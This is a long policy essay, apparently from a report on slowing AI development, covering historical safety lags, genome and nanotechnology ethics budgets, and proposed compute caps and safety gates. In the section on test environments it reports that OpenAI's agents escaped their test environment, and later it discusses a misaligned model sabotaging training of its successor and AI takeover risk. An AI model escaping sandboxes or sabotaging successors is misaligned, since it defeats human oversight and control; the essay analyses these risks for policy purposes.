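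*Not Originally Intended*, in the Claremont Review of Books, goes further, arguing that owners already had strong incentives to prevent explosions and lacked only the knowledge. Deaths on land make this doubtful. The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, and in 1905, long after engineers understood the problem, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain. IEEE PSES's reprint attributes Britain's lower toll to stricter enforcement of high standards. The United States had about twice Britain's population, which explains little of the difference.

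### Medicines

In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had safely taken as tablets and powder. A chemist there dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and began shipping it in early September. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that patients consumed just under six gallons and that more than 100 died, many of them children.

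Medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it. But the drug law of 1906 did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The sale would have been legal if the company had called it a "solution".

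A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history. President Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938, less than ten months after the first shipments. The new law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, though they could sell it if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

Thalidomide was a harder problem because nobody had identified the danger. The German company Grünenthal introduced it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Sellers in 46 countries advertised it as completely safe. In 1961 two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, independently confirmed that it caused severe birth defects, and most countries had withdrawn it by 1962. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Mice, the usual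 test animals, would have given poor warning because they are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys.

The law still made a great difference. West Germany had no effective drug law, and thalidomide harmed about 5,000 children there, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the drug because she found the company's evidence of safety inadequate, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. She did not have to prove that it caused birth defects. A rule that requires sellers to prove safety can work before anyone knows what the danger is.

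But the American rule covered only sales. About 20,000 US patients took thalidomide in an unregulated clinical trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. An AI rule that covered only public releases would leave a similar gap for models that a company tests or uses internally.

The near miss helped pass another pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962. The law required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug and to report harmful effects afterwards. They also had to prove that the drug worked. Thalidomide might well have met this requirement, since it was a very effective sedative. In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster built support for a bill that legislators had already written, and not every part of the bill addressed what had gone wrong.

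### Cars

Driving was extremely dangerous at first. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the US Federal Highway Administration, puts the death rate at 36 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1900 and 40 in 1907. The rate fell to about 18 by the mid-1920s, when cars were common, and to 5.5 by 1967.

For decades, safety campaigns focused on roads and drivers' behaviour, but crash researchers asked why some people survived. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived falls from great heights. He found that the body can withstand very large forces if they are spread over a wide area and a little more time. The rigid steering columns and hard dashboards of the period concentrated the force on a smaller area over a shorter time. In the 1950s John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to measure how much deceleration a person in a harness could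 bear. Volvo's Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the design.

By 1960, American carmakers had most of the knowledge they needed to make cars safer. But many in the industry believed that safety did not sell, and no federal law required it. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed car design for deaths and injuries. The next year, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles. From 1968, new cars had to have seat belts.

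A safeguard can be cheap and widely available and still do little if people don't use it. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt. States began to require belt use in 1984, a quarter of a century after Bohlin's design.

The effect of the 1966 law on deaths is disputed. Claremont Review of Books points out that deaths per mile had been falling at about the same rate for three decades before the federal safety agency, NHTSA, existed. Long-run figures support this. The death rate fell by about 3.2 percent a year from the mid-1930s to 1967, then by about 2.7 percent a year to 2025, when NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* put it at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles.

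Comparing shorter periods, however, shows that the decline sped up, from only 0.8 percent a year in the decade before 1967 to 4.8 percent a year in the decade after. Lower speed limits, introduced after the 1973 oil crisis, explain some of the improvement. But progress had nearly stalled before 1967, and it seems unlikely to have recovered so quickly without the new standards.

### Civil nuclear power

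The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating civil nuclear power. The first full-scale American civil plant opened in 1957, and in the 1960s utilities began ordering dozens of much larger reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own researchers, doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. The commission had a reason to play down these doubts because its job included promoting nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

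The new commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team listed events that could start an accident, worked out how pumps, valves and operators could then fail, and combined the probabilities. They estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Regulators had concentrated on a large pipe suddenly breaking, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger. A 1978 review praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

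In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, but the reactor was ruined. The accident was close to the kind that Rasmussen's team had warned about. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so no serious damage followed, and the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

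Regulators then required better operator training, clearer control rooms and stronger emergency plans. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons from incidents. As with the Franklin Institute's report, the important findings were published years before they changed practice.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer. No one had been harmed at that point, and biologists did not know whether the experiments were dangerous.

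In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter that asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, went on sale in the early 1980s, so the safeguards preceded commercial use by about six years.

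Several conditions made this pause unusually easy. Only a modest number of laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold funding. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so although a researcher who waited might lose credit for being first, no company lost a market worth billions. The pause was also narrow and short, and scientists could study the hazard with methods they already had.

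Critics object that the scientists chose which questions to discuss. The meeting concentrated on laboratory accidents and largely set aside biological weapons, the genetic alteration of people, and who would own and profit from the results. (The Human Genome Project later reserved part of its research budget for some of these questions.) Few participants came from outside science. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that defining the problem so narrowly helped scientists keep control of the field. The guidelines also did not bind private companies.

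The feared infections never appeared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. The experiments may have been fairly safe all along, so Asilomar is weak evidence that the pause prevented harm, though it is good evidence that researchers can agree to pause.

### The lags compared

The dates below involve judgement, particularly for when a technology came into wide use and when a safeguard became effective.

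| Technology | Wide use | Danger understood | Effective safeguard | Lag after wide use | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1820s | 1836 | 1852 | About 30 years | Knowledge, then law |
| Liquid sulfanilamide | 1937 | Before 1937 | 1938 | Under 1 year | Law |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961–1962 | 4–5 years | Knowledge; in West Germany also law |
| Cars | 1920s | 1940s–1950s | 1968 for belts, 1984 onwards for their use | 40–60 years | Incentives and law |
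| Nuclear power | Early 1970s | 1975 | Early 1980s | About 10 years | Conflicting incentives, poor sharing of knowledge |
| Recombinant DNA | Early 1980s | Suspected by 1974 | 1976 | None (about 6 years early) | No delay |

The sulfanilamide lag looks short partly because the lag in the table starts from one product. The law did not require evidence of safety until 32 years after the inadequate law of 1906.

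### The Collingridge dilemma and the law's pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that appears in most of these cases. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. When Congress passed the car safety law in 1966, Americans owned more than 90 million vehicles, and a standard for new cars took over a decade to reach most vehicles on the road.

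Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct later, and looking hard for early signs of error. Some AI decisions are difficult to correct. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get the copies back, whereas in 1937 FDA staff and others tracked down more than 234 of the 240 gallons of sulfanilamide elixir. Slowing development could lengthen the period in which people know something about the harm and can still act on it.

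Legal scholars use the term *pacing problem* for a related idea, that technology changes faster than the law. (Here "pacing" does not mean the policy of slowing AI.) *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant and others, makes this case. Legislatures are slow and have many other things to do, and a statute written for the current version of a technology may not fit later versions.

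Rapid technological change is a poor explanation for the delay in regulating steamboats. The basic design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s, and the Franklin Institute had published its findings on boiler explosions. Congress still did not pass an effective safety law until 1852, so a slower technology would not obviously have produced a faster law. Congress lacked the will to regulate private business.

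Legislators can reduce the law's lag by letting an agency write detailed rules, and the 1852 law is an early example. It required fusible metal plugs, which would melt if a boiler got too hot, but direct steam pressure could ruin them. In 1854 the inspectors' board banned boilers that exposed the metal to the steam, without waiting for Congress to amend the law (Mashaw). Agencies also make mistakes. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) judges one safety device that the Treasury introduced under the same act to be a failure.

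### How far the cases carry over to AI

Boilers and thalidomide are weak evidence that safeguards always come late, or that they will for AI, because people remember these cases for killing or injuring so many. Suppose that safeguards came in time for 80 of 100 technologies, and that historians write mainly about the other 20. The average lag in their books would then be a poor guide to the typical technology. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) cites a complaint about a different selection problem, that historians prefer successful reforms to failed ones. That would make lags look too short, since a safeguard that never arrived has no arrival date from which to calculate a lag.

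A third kind of selection matters for the worst risks. The historical record can show how societies recover from accidents, but it cannot include one that nobody survived, because no historians would be left to study it.

Most of the safeguards came from accidents that society survived, usually many of them. About 230 American steamboats blew up in the three decades after 1816, and each explosion was a local disaster that gave investigators another case to study. Learning from accidents should work for much of the harm that AI does, including fraud, bad medical advice and most cyberattacks, but it does not work for an irreversible loss of human control.

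Nuclear power and recombinant DNA are better comparisons for that danger, because experts in both fields tried to reason about accidents that had not yet happened. Rasmussen's team identified the right type of accident but was too confident in its numbers, while the biologists probably overestimated the risk of recombinant DNA. Today's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe could likewise be too high or too low.

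The reasons safeguards lagged matter more for AI policy than the average length of the lag. Extra time helps most when knowledge is missing, provided that someone uses it for research. Watt's resistance to high-pressure steam delayed the danger but did not produce a science of boilers. The Franklin Institute produced one in about six years once it had a budget. When a law or an incentive is missing, extra time may achieve nothing. Carmakers, for example, could have fitted good seat belts years before they had to.

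AI seems to lack all three to some degree. Nobody knows how to align superhuman systems reliably, competition rewards speed, and the first state laws on frontier AI are very new. A slowdown would address the first problem directly and the second while it lasted. It would also give legislators more time, but that may not be enough to produce effective laws, since legislators in the 1840s had time too.

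Even the fastest response in the table would be slow for AI. About ten months passed between the first sulfanilamide shipments and the new law, even though Congress already had the bill before it. In that time, the best AI model would gain about 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Instead of waiting for accidents, researchers can cause failures on purpose where they do little harm, as the Franklin Institute did when it burst boilers in a quarry. The nearest equivalent for AI is a sealed test environment, but it is less dependable because AI agents may look for a way out. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

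## Fixed budget shares for ethics and safety in genomics and nanotechnology

Two US research programmes are the nearest precedents for a spending ratio in AI. The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, reserved a share of its budget to study its effects on society. The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials measuring roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Its agencies report what they spend on safety research, but no law sets a minimum.

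### The genome project's 5 percent

In October 1988 James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the first director of the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced at a press conference that part of the project's budget would pay for research on its social effects. *Adapt or perish?*, a history of such programmes, describes the announcement as sudden and unexpected. There was good reason to fund this research, since eugenics had led to forced sterilisation in the United States and helped inspire the Holocaust, and healthy people might one day lose jobs or health insurance because of a genetic test.

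The research became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts that it started with 3 percent of the NIH genome budget and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other sponsor, contributed 3 percent of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that a set-aside would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously".

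In 1993 Congress required the NIH to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its genome project funding on ethical issues. The requirement is still in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, but the director of the genome institute may spend less in a given year after certifying to Congress that too few proposals on ethical issues meet the required standards. An AI ratio could include a similar exception, so that a company without enough good safety projects would not have to fund bad ones.

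The NIH programme spent $1.57 million in 1990 and about $22 million in 2020, 14 times as much before adjusting for inflation. The law sets its funding as a percentage of each year's budget, so it did not have to negotiate each increase. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge did not grow with the company.

The programme has received little more than the legal minimum. Between 2018 and 2021 it received between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of the money that the genome institute spent on outside researchers. Its share of the institute's whole budget, which also pays for in-house science, was lower.

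Researchers competed for the money by submitting proposals. The NIH listed nine topics in 1990, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, and decisions about having children. By September 1991 it had funded 25 grants and ten conferences. In 2020 researchers chose the subject for 68 percent of the money and the institute for the rest. About 18 percent of the budget went to training, which is one reason new people still enter the field.

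### From research grants to a law on genetic discrimination

The clearest policy results concern discrimination. In the early 1990s a joint NIH and Department of Energy working group set up a task force on genetic information and insurance, and its recommendations went into President Clinton's health care bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped health insurers from treating a genetic risk in a healthy person as an existing illness. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, but it does not cover life insurance.

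It is hard to say how much credit the programme deserves for the 2008 act. Dolan and colleagues list the act among the programme's concrete results, but patients' groups and legislators had also worked on the issue for years, and Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds. The research seems to have given legislators a well-studied problem and some draft solutions. They still passed the act only 18 years after the programme began and five years after the genome sequence was completed.

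The programme had more direct influence on how scientists work. ELSI research improved the consent forms for genomic studies and shaped the NIH's rules for sharing participants' data. It also informed a government report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, which had patented human genes.

### Who controlled the ethics money?

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Watson himself. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". The law professor Lori Andrews, who chaired the working group from 1995, reported a harsher remark, that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". That remark is second-hand, and Andrews had resigned in protest.

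Andrews resigned in February 1996, after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. She accused the genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then ordered an outside review, which found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and the committees that replaced the group mostly advised on grants.

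The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly took over from Andrews, thought a split of 95 percent for science and 5 percent for social consequences was absurd, because the gap between the diseases genetic tests could reveal and those doctors could treat was growing. "What about 50:50?" he asked. More money would have paid for more studies without settling whether Collins could veto them.

Other critics argued that researchers who depended on the genome budget would help the public to accept genomics, and would study how to apply it instead of whether to pursue it. In 1992 a congressional committee recommended an independent advisory commission. In 2005 the programme's own advisers wrote that, as a federal grants programme, it lacked the legal power to present policy recommendations effectively to Congress.

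Defenders such as Dolan and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to require every research programme to show a direct effect on policy. They say that before this one existed, policymakers had almost no literature to use on the social effects of a new technology. They also note that much of the working group's policy role passed to other bodies, including committees that advised the health secretary. They add that grants were open to any US scholar, while a commission would have had only a few members.

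These are good arguments for funding the research, but they don't address the complaint about independence. Dolan and colleagues themselves believe agencies outside the NIH should make the policy.

### Nanotechnology's safety share

Very small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material, and some can enter cells or perhaps the brain. In 2008, more than 500 consumer products, such as stain-resistant clothes, may already have contained such particles, and scientists did not know which particles were dangerous.

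The nanotechnology initiative has no research budget of its own. Each agency decides what to spend, and the initiative adds up the figures:

| Fiscal year | Safety spending | Share of all federal nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | 3% |
| 2008 (projected) | $59 million | 4% |
| 2009 (requested) | $76.4 million | 5% |
| 2010 | $90 million | about 5% |
| 2024 | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
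| 2025 (estimated) | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (requested) | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The share kept rising after 2010 and passed 7 percent, according to NIST, the federal standards agency. The figures from 2024 onwards come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). They cover a category called "responsible development", which differs from the older safety category, so the long-run fall is only approximate.

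The last two rows use the same category, however, and the president's request would cut its funding by 68 percent, compared with 32 percent for nanotechnology research as a whole. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which reported in 2006 that all its nanotechnology research was about safety, would get nothing. A 5 percent minimum like the genome programme's would have required about $72 million for safety.

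### The call for 10 percent

In April 2008 Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, held a hearing on a draft bill that would have reserved at least 10 percent of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget for environmental, health and safety research. He argued that the initiative had been slow to build an adequate safety programme, and that public fear could harm nanotechnology as it had harmed nuclear power and genetically modified food.

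*Gordon* (2008) reports in Nextgov that the head of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry trade group, called 10 percent reasonable. Andrew Maynard, a nanotechnology safety expert at the Woodrow Wilson Center, said that "any less would risk compromising the success of nanotechnology".

Floyd Kvamme, who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, opposed the minimum in testimony included in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008). He called the percentage arbitrary and wanted agencies to fund whatever gaps a scientific review identified. He also doubted that anyone could divide projects neatly into safety and non-safety. Because each agency controlled its own money, he did not see how a minimum across all of them could work.

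The last objection is strong. If 13 agencies must jointly reach 10 percent and have reached only 5, each can reasonably expect the others to make up the difference. The genome project avoided this problem because each of its two sponsors had its own share. A ratio for AI would likewise have to apply to each developer separately.

Kvamme's preference for scientific priorities over percentages sounds sensible, but it required a good list of priorities with funding for each. The government had published a safety research strategy two months earlier, and the committee's staff noted that it gave no timetable or funding levels. The Tan Sheet's *Bill Takes Small Step Toward More Nanotech Research, Commercialization* (2008) reported that in December the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, concluded that the initiative still lacked "an overarching research strategy".

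The 10 percent minimum seems to have disappeared from the bill within weeks. AIP's *Nanotechnology Bill Moves to Floor* (2008) describes a version with spending plans and a public database of safety projects, but mentions no minimum. The House passed the bill 407 to 6, but the Senate did not act on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013).

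Safety's share still rose from 3 percent to more than 7 percent. Political attention can evidently raise spending without a legal minimum, but it did not secure the higher share.

### Which projects were about risk?

In *Nanotechnology* (2008), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research for 2006. It found that 22 of them, worth about $6.5 million, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Excluding all 22 lowers safety's share of nanotechnology research spending from about 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

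The cause was mostly a badly designed form. Until 2004 agencies could report such projects under "environmental improvement". When the initiative abolished that category, officials moved the projects to safety, the closest one left. They had no quota to meet, so this differs from the deliberate relabelling that a required AI safety share might encourage.

The official total also left out relevant work. The Food and Drug Administration paid for 15 safety projects from its operating funds, and the initiative did not count them because the agency had no research budget. NIH studies of drug delivery also produced information about toxicity, but safety was not their main purpose.

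John Marburger, the president's science adviser, replied that the figures were "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and doubted that more detailed guidance would improve coordination. He agreed only to discuss how agencies followed the existing guidance. When GAO looked again in 2012, 18 percent of the 2010 projects it reviewed did not clearly have risk as their main focus, the same share as in the first audit.

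ELSI spending was easier to count because most of it went through a single grants office. But a separate office can lose touch with the science, and the programme's advisers repeatedly asked it to work more closely with genome researchers. Representative Vernon Ehlers wanted nanotechnology safety research built into product development, since each product may behave differently. This approach would probably make the research more useful, but it would also make the spending figures less reliable. AI companies face the same choice between a separate safety team and safety work spread across every team.

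### Did the money follow the risk?

Even correctly labelled safety money can go to low-priority questions and miss obvious ones. GAO compared the 97 remaining nanotechnology projects, worth about $30 million, with a list of research needs that the agencies published in 2007. In the four areas where the agencies had ranked the needs, 43 percent of projects addressed the top two and 37 percent addressed the bottom two. No project mainly studied how the general public was exposed to these materials through factories or consumer products. The projects had started before the list appeared, so these findings are weak evidence that agencies ignored their own priorities.

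In genomics, the topics studied depended largely on what scholars proposed. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic studies. The budget share was about 5 percent both in 1991, when genetic testing was rare, and in 2021, when it was common, so it did not follow the risk either.

### What a set-aside secures

A legal minimum appears to make a programme last. The Department of Energy's 3 percent, which the 1993 law did not cover, ended when the department closed its ethics programme. The NIH's 5 percent survived the 1996 dispute, the end of the sequencing project and several changes of director. Over three decades it funded the training of successive groups of researchers and created a field that other countries copied, often with shares of 2 to 5 percent. Two sponsors are a small sample, but the nanotechnology figures support the same conclusion.

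Fixed budget shares gave ethics and safety researchers no control over the pace of research. ELSI researchers could publish and advise, but they could not delay the sequencing, which finished two years ahead of its original schedule. The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines were much stronger in this respect because breaking them could mean losing grants. Nanotechnology safety research could help agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration act against a dangerous product, but their power to do so came from other laws. At least one campaign group wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 edition of *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, but a larger safety budget would not have led to one.

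This limit probably made set-asides easier to get. Watson valued the ethics programme as protection for the genome project, and Gordon told his committee that safety research would reduce the uncertainty holding back commercial nanotechnology. People who want a technology to advance quickly can support a set-aside for those reasons, but would probably oppose a rule that let safety researchers stop the work.

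An AI set-aside could still achieve more than ELSI did. Much ELSI research could take effect only if someone else changed a law or a medical practice, whereas a developer can build a better alignment method or misuse safeguard into its next model. But a share of the compute would not give a developer's safety team the power to stop the training of a model it found too dangerous to train.

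## Rules that would tie the speed of development to safety

A set-aside pays for safety research without slowing anything else. In the second half of 2026, researchers and executives proposed rules that would limit the speed of capability research itself. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three types:

- Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that developers put into capability research.
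- Safety gates let a developer continue only once it has met a safety standard.
- Speed limits cap how much progress developers may make at a time.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks lasting restraint would need all three in sequence. He also expects politicians to try to slow AI down soon, even if no one has designed a good way to do it. In that case, he thinks they would use blunt methods such as shutting down a lab or banning new models. A moderate limit might prevent such a crackdown, so pacing could suit even people who want AI to advance quickly.

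### Compute floors and a compute cap

Input limits are popular because compute is fairly easy to measure. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government, starting with the temporary pause described earlier. The second, a pair of compute floors, would require each developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would also advance capability, about as much as using another 5 percent of compute for capability research would.

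A developer could evade the customer floor by selling its model's services to a firm that uses them to produce training data, then buying that data. The group would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

The obvious way for a developer to evade the safety floor is to relabel capability research as safety research. The group would therefore require developers to publish whatever research they do with the compute reserved for safety, instead of judging whether it counts as safety research. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to do this. An auditor would mainly have to check that the developer had published its code and results. The developer could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

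If developers had to publish everything, however, they would keep their best methods out of safety experiments, and researchers would end up studying outdated systems. The group would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for others. Publication removes only the private motive for capability research, and any advance a developer published would still speed up everyone else.

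For these reasons the group would start the safety floor at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if developers spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the compute seemed to produce more safety than capability, and then raise the floor to perhaps 25 percent. Anthropic's reported 6 percent of research compute comes to roughly 4 percent of all its compute, so a 5 percent floor would require little change from the company except publication.

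In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler rule on the group's blog. From January 2027, it would cap capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. In their invented disclosure, capability research takes 66 percent of compute, including the small part of the compute for serving customers that produces output the company later trains on. A 15 percent cap would divide that by 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's does, it takes about 13 months to grow by that factor. The company's research compute would therefore be about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap.

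That would mean a 13-month delay if progress depended only on compute. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

A cap on a *share* also lets the amount of research compute keep growing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a stricter version that would cap spending on AI research at a fixed amount, 10 percent of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026. If total spending grew fourfold a year, that cap would be 2.5 percent of the total after one year and about 0.6 percent after two. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* describes another variant, which combines a hard cap on research compute with a tax below the cap that rises with the amount used.

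### How much does research compute matter?

METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, which might suggest restricting the use of AI in research and leaving the chips alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and by Tadepalli's estimate, counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

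speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, cutting research compute from 66 to 15 percent of the total would roughly halve the speed of progress if people did all the labour (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.51). But AI agents also need compute, which Dean and Larsen count as capability research. If agents did all the labour, the cap would cut labour as well as research compute, and progress would fall to 23 percent of its earlier speed. A compute cap should therefore slow progress more as AI does more of the research. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

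### Using only older models for research

The AI Futures Project's third option would let developers use AI to do AI research, but only models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest. If progress became four times as fast, the gap would be 42 points. The rule would hold developers back most when progress is fastest, so people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research would lose little by accepting it.

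The delay would also reduce the danger that a misaligned model helping to train its successor could sabotage the work or pass on its own goals, because the rule would keep the most capable models out of that work for nine months. Developers would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, so outsiders would have time to respond.

The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if developers exploited them. The exemptions require distinguishing this work from capability research, the same problem that publication was supposed to solve for the safety floor.

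### A cap on monthly risk

Floors, caps and age limits all slow research regardless of how dangerous it is, so a developer that finds a much safer way to build its models gets no extra freedom. The AI Futures Project's fourth option, a safety gate, would give developers an incentive to find one. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's planned work, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover per month.

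The 1 percent comes from judgments that Gan also used: an 18-month takeoff at full speed, and a gate that lowers the risk from 75 to around 40 percent while the US stays ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. At a 1 percent risk in each, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^54, or 58 percent, which leaves a risk of about 42 percent.

But a gate that works would lengthen the takeoff period. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same average over 90 company-months would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the average would have to be just under 0.6 percent a month. The legal limit could be higher than the average, since the group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones.

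The group calls the threshold "enormously high" in one sense and compares it with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an outcome that could include human extinction. The group still expects developers to find it extremely hard to keep the risk down to even 1 percent, because each training run could produce a more capable model than anyone planned for.

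The aviation limit also rests on far better evidence, because engineers can test parts until they fail and study decades of flights. Nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers, and a METR assessment that the group cites as a precedent gives no numerical estimate of risk.

### Would a gate close when it should?

In August, the AI Futures Project called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal system but said it needed preparation. By late November, Westover was arguing on the group's blog against relying on safety gates for now. He considers the common version, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it.

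His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgments while companies pressed them to approve. He expects developers to continue as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a high risk partly support him.

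Westover also thinks such a gate would take effect too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. A gate on deployment also wouldn't stop someone from stealing a company's methods before the company has built the dangerous model. It could even discourage useful tests, since a risky cybersecurity test might cause the incident that gets the developer's model blocked.

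Westover also worries, to a lesser extent, that a gate might stay closed too long and let an adversary overtake the US. A gate can be too lax or too strict because assessors cannot measure the risk well. These are good objections to using a gate as the only rule, but a gate might still help alongside a compute cap. Westover himself wants risk assessments to inform the pace of development, and his plan includes building a science of risk assessment during a slowdown.

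Some proposed rules would require an evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined one such framework, under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate frontier models. A developer could release a model anyway if the evaluation missed its deadline.

### The companies' own gates

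Developers set their own safety conditions for continuing development before governments considered any. Anthropic's 2023 framework, which contained the promise to pause, matched each level of dangerous capability with the safeguards it required. Under frameworks of this kind, if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the developer must have certain protections or stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those thresholds.

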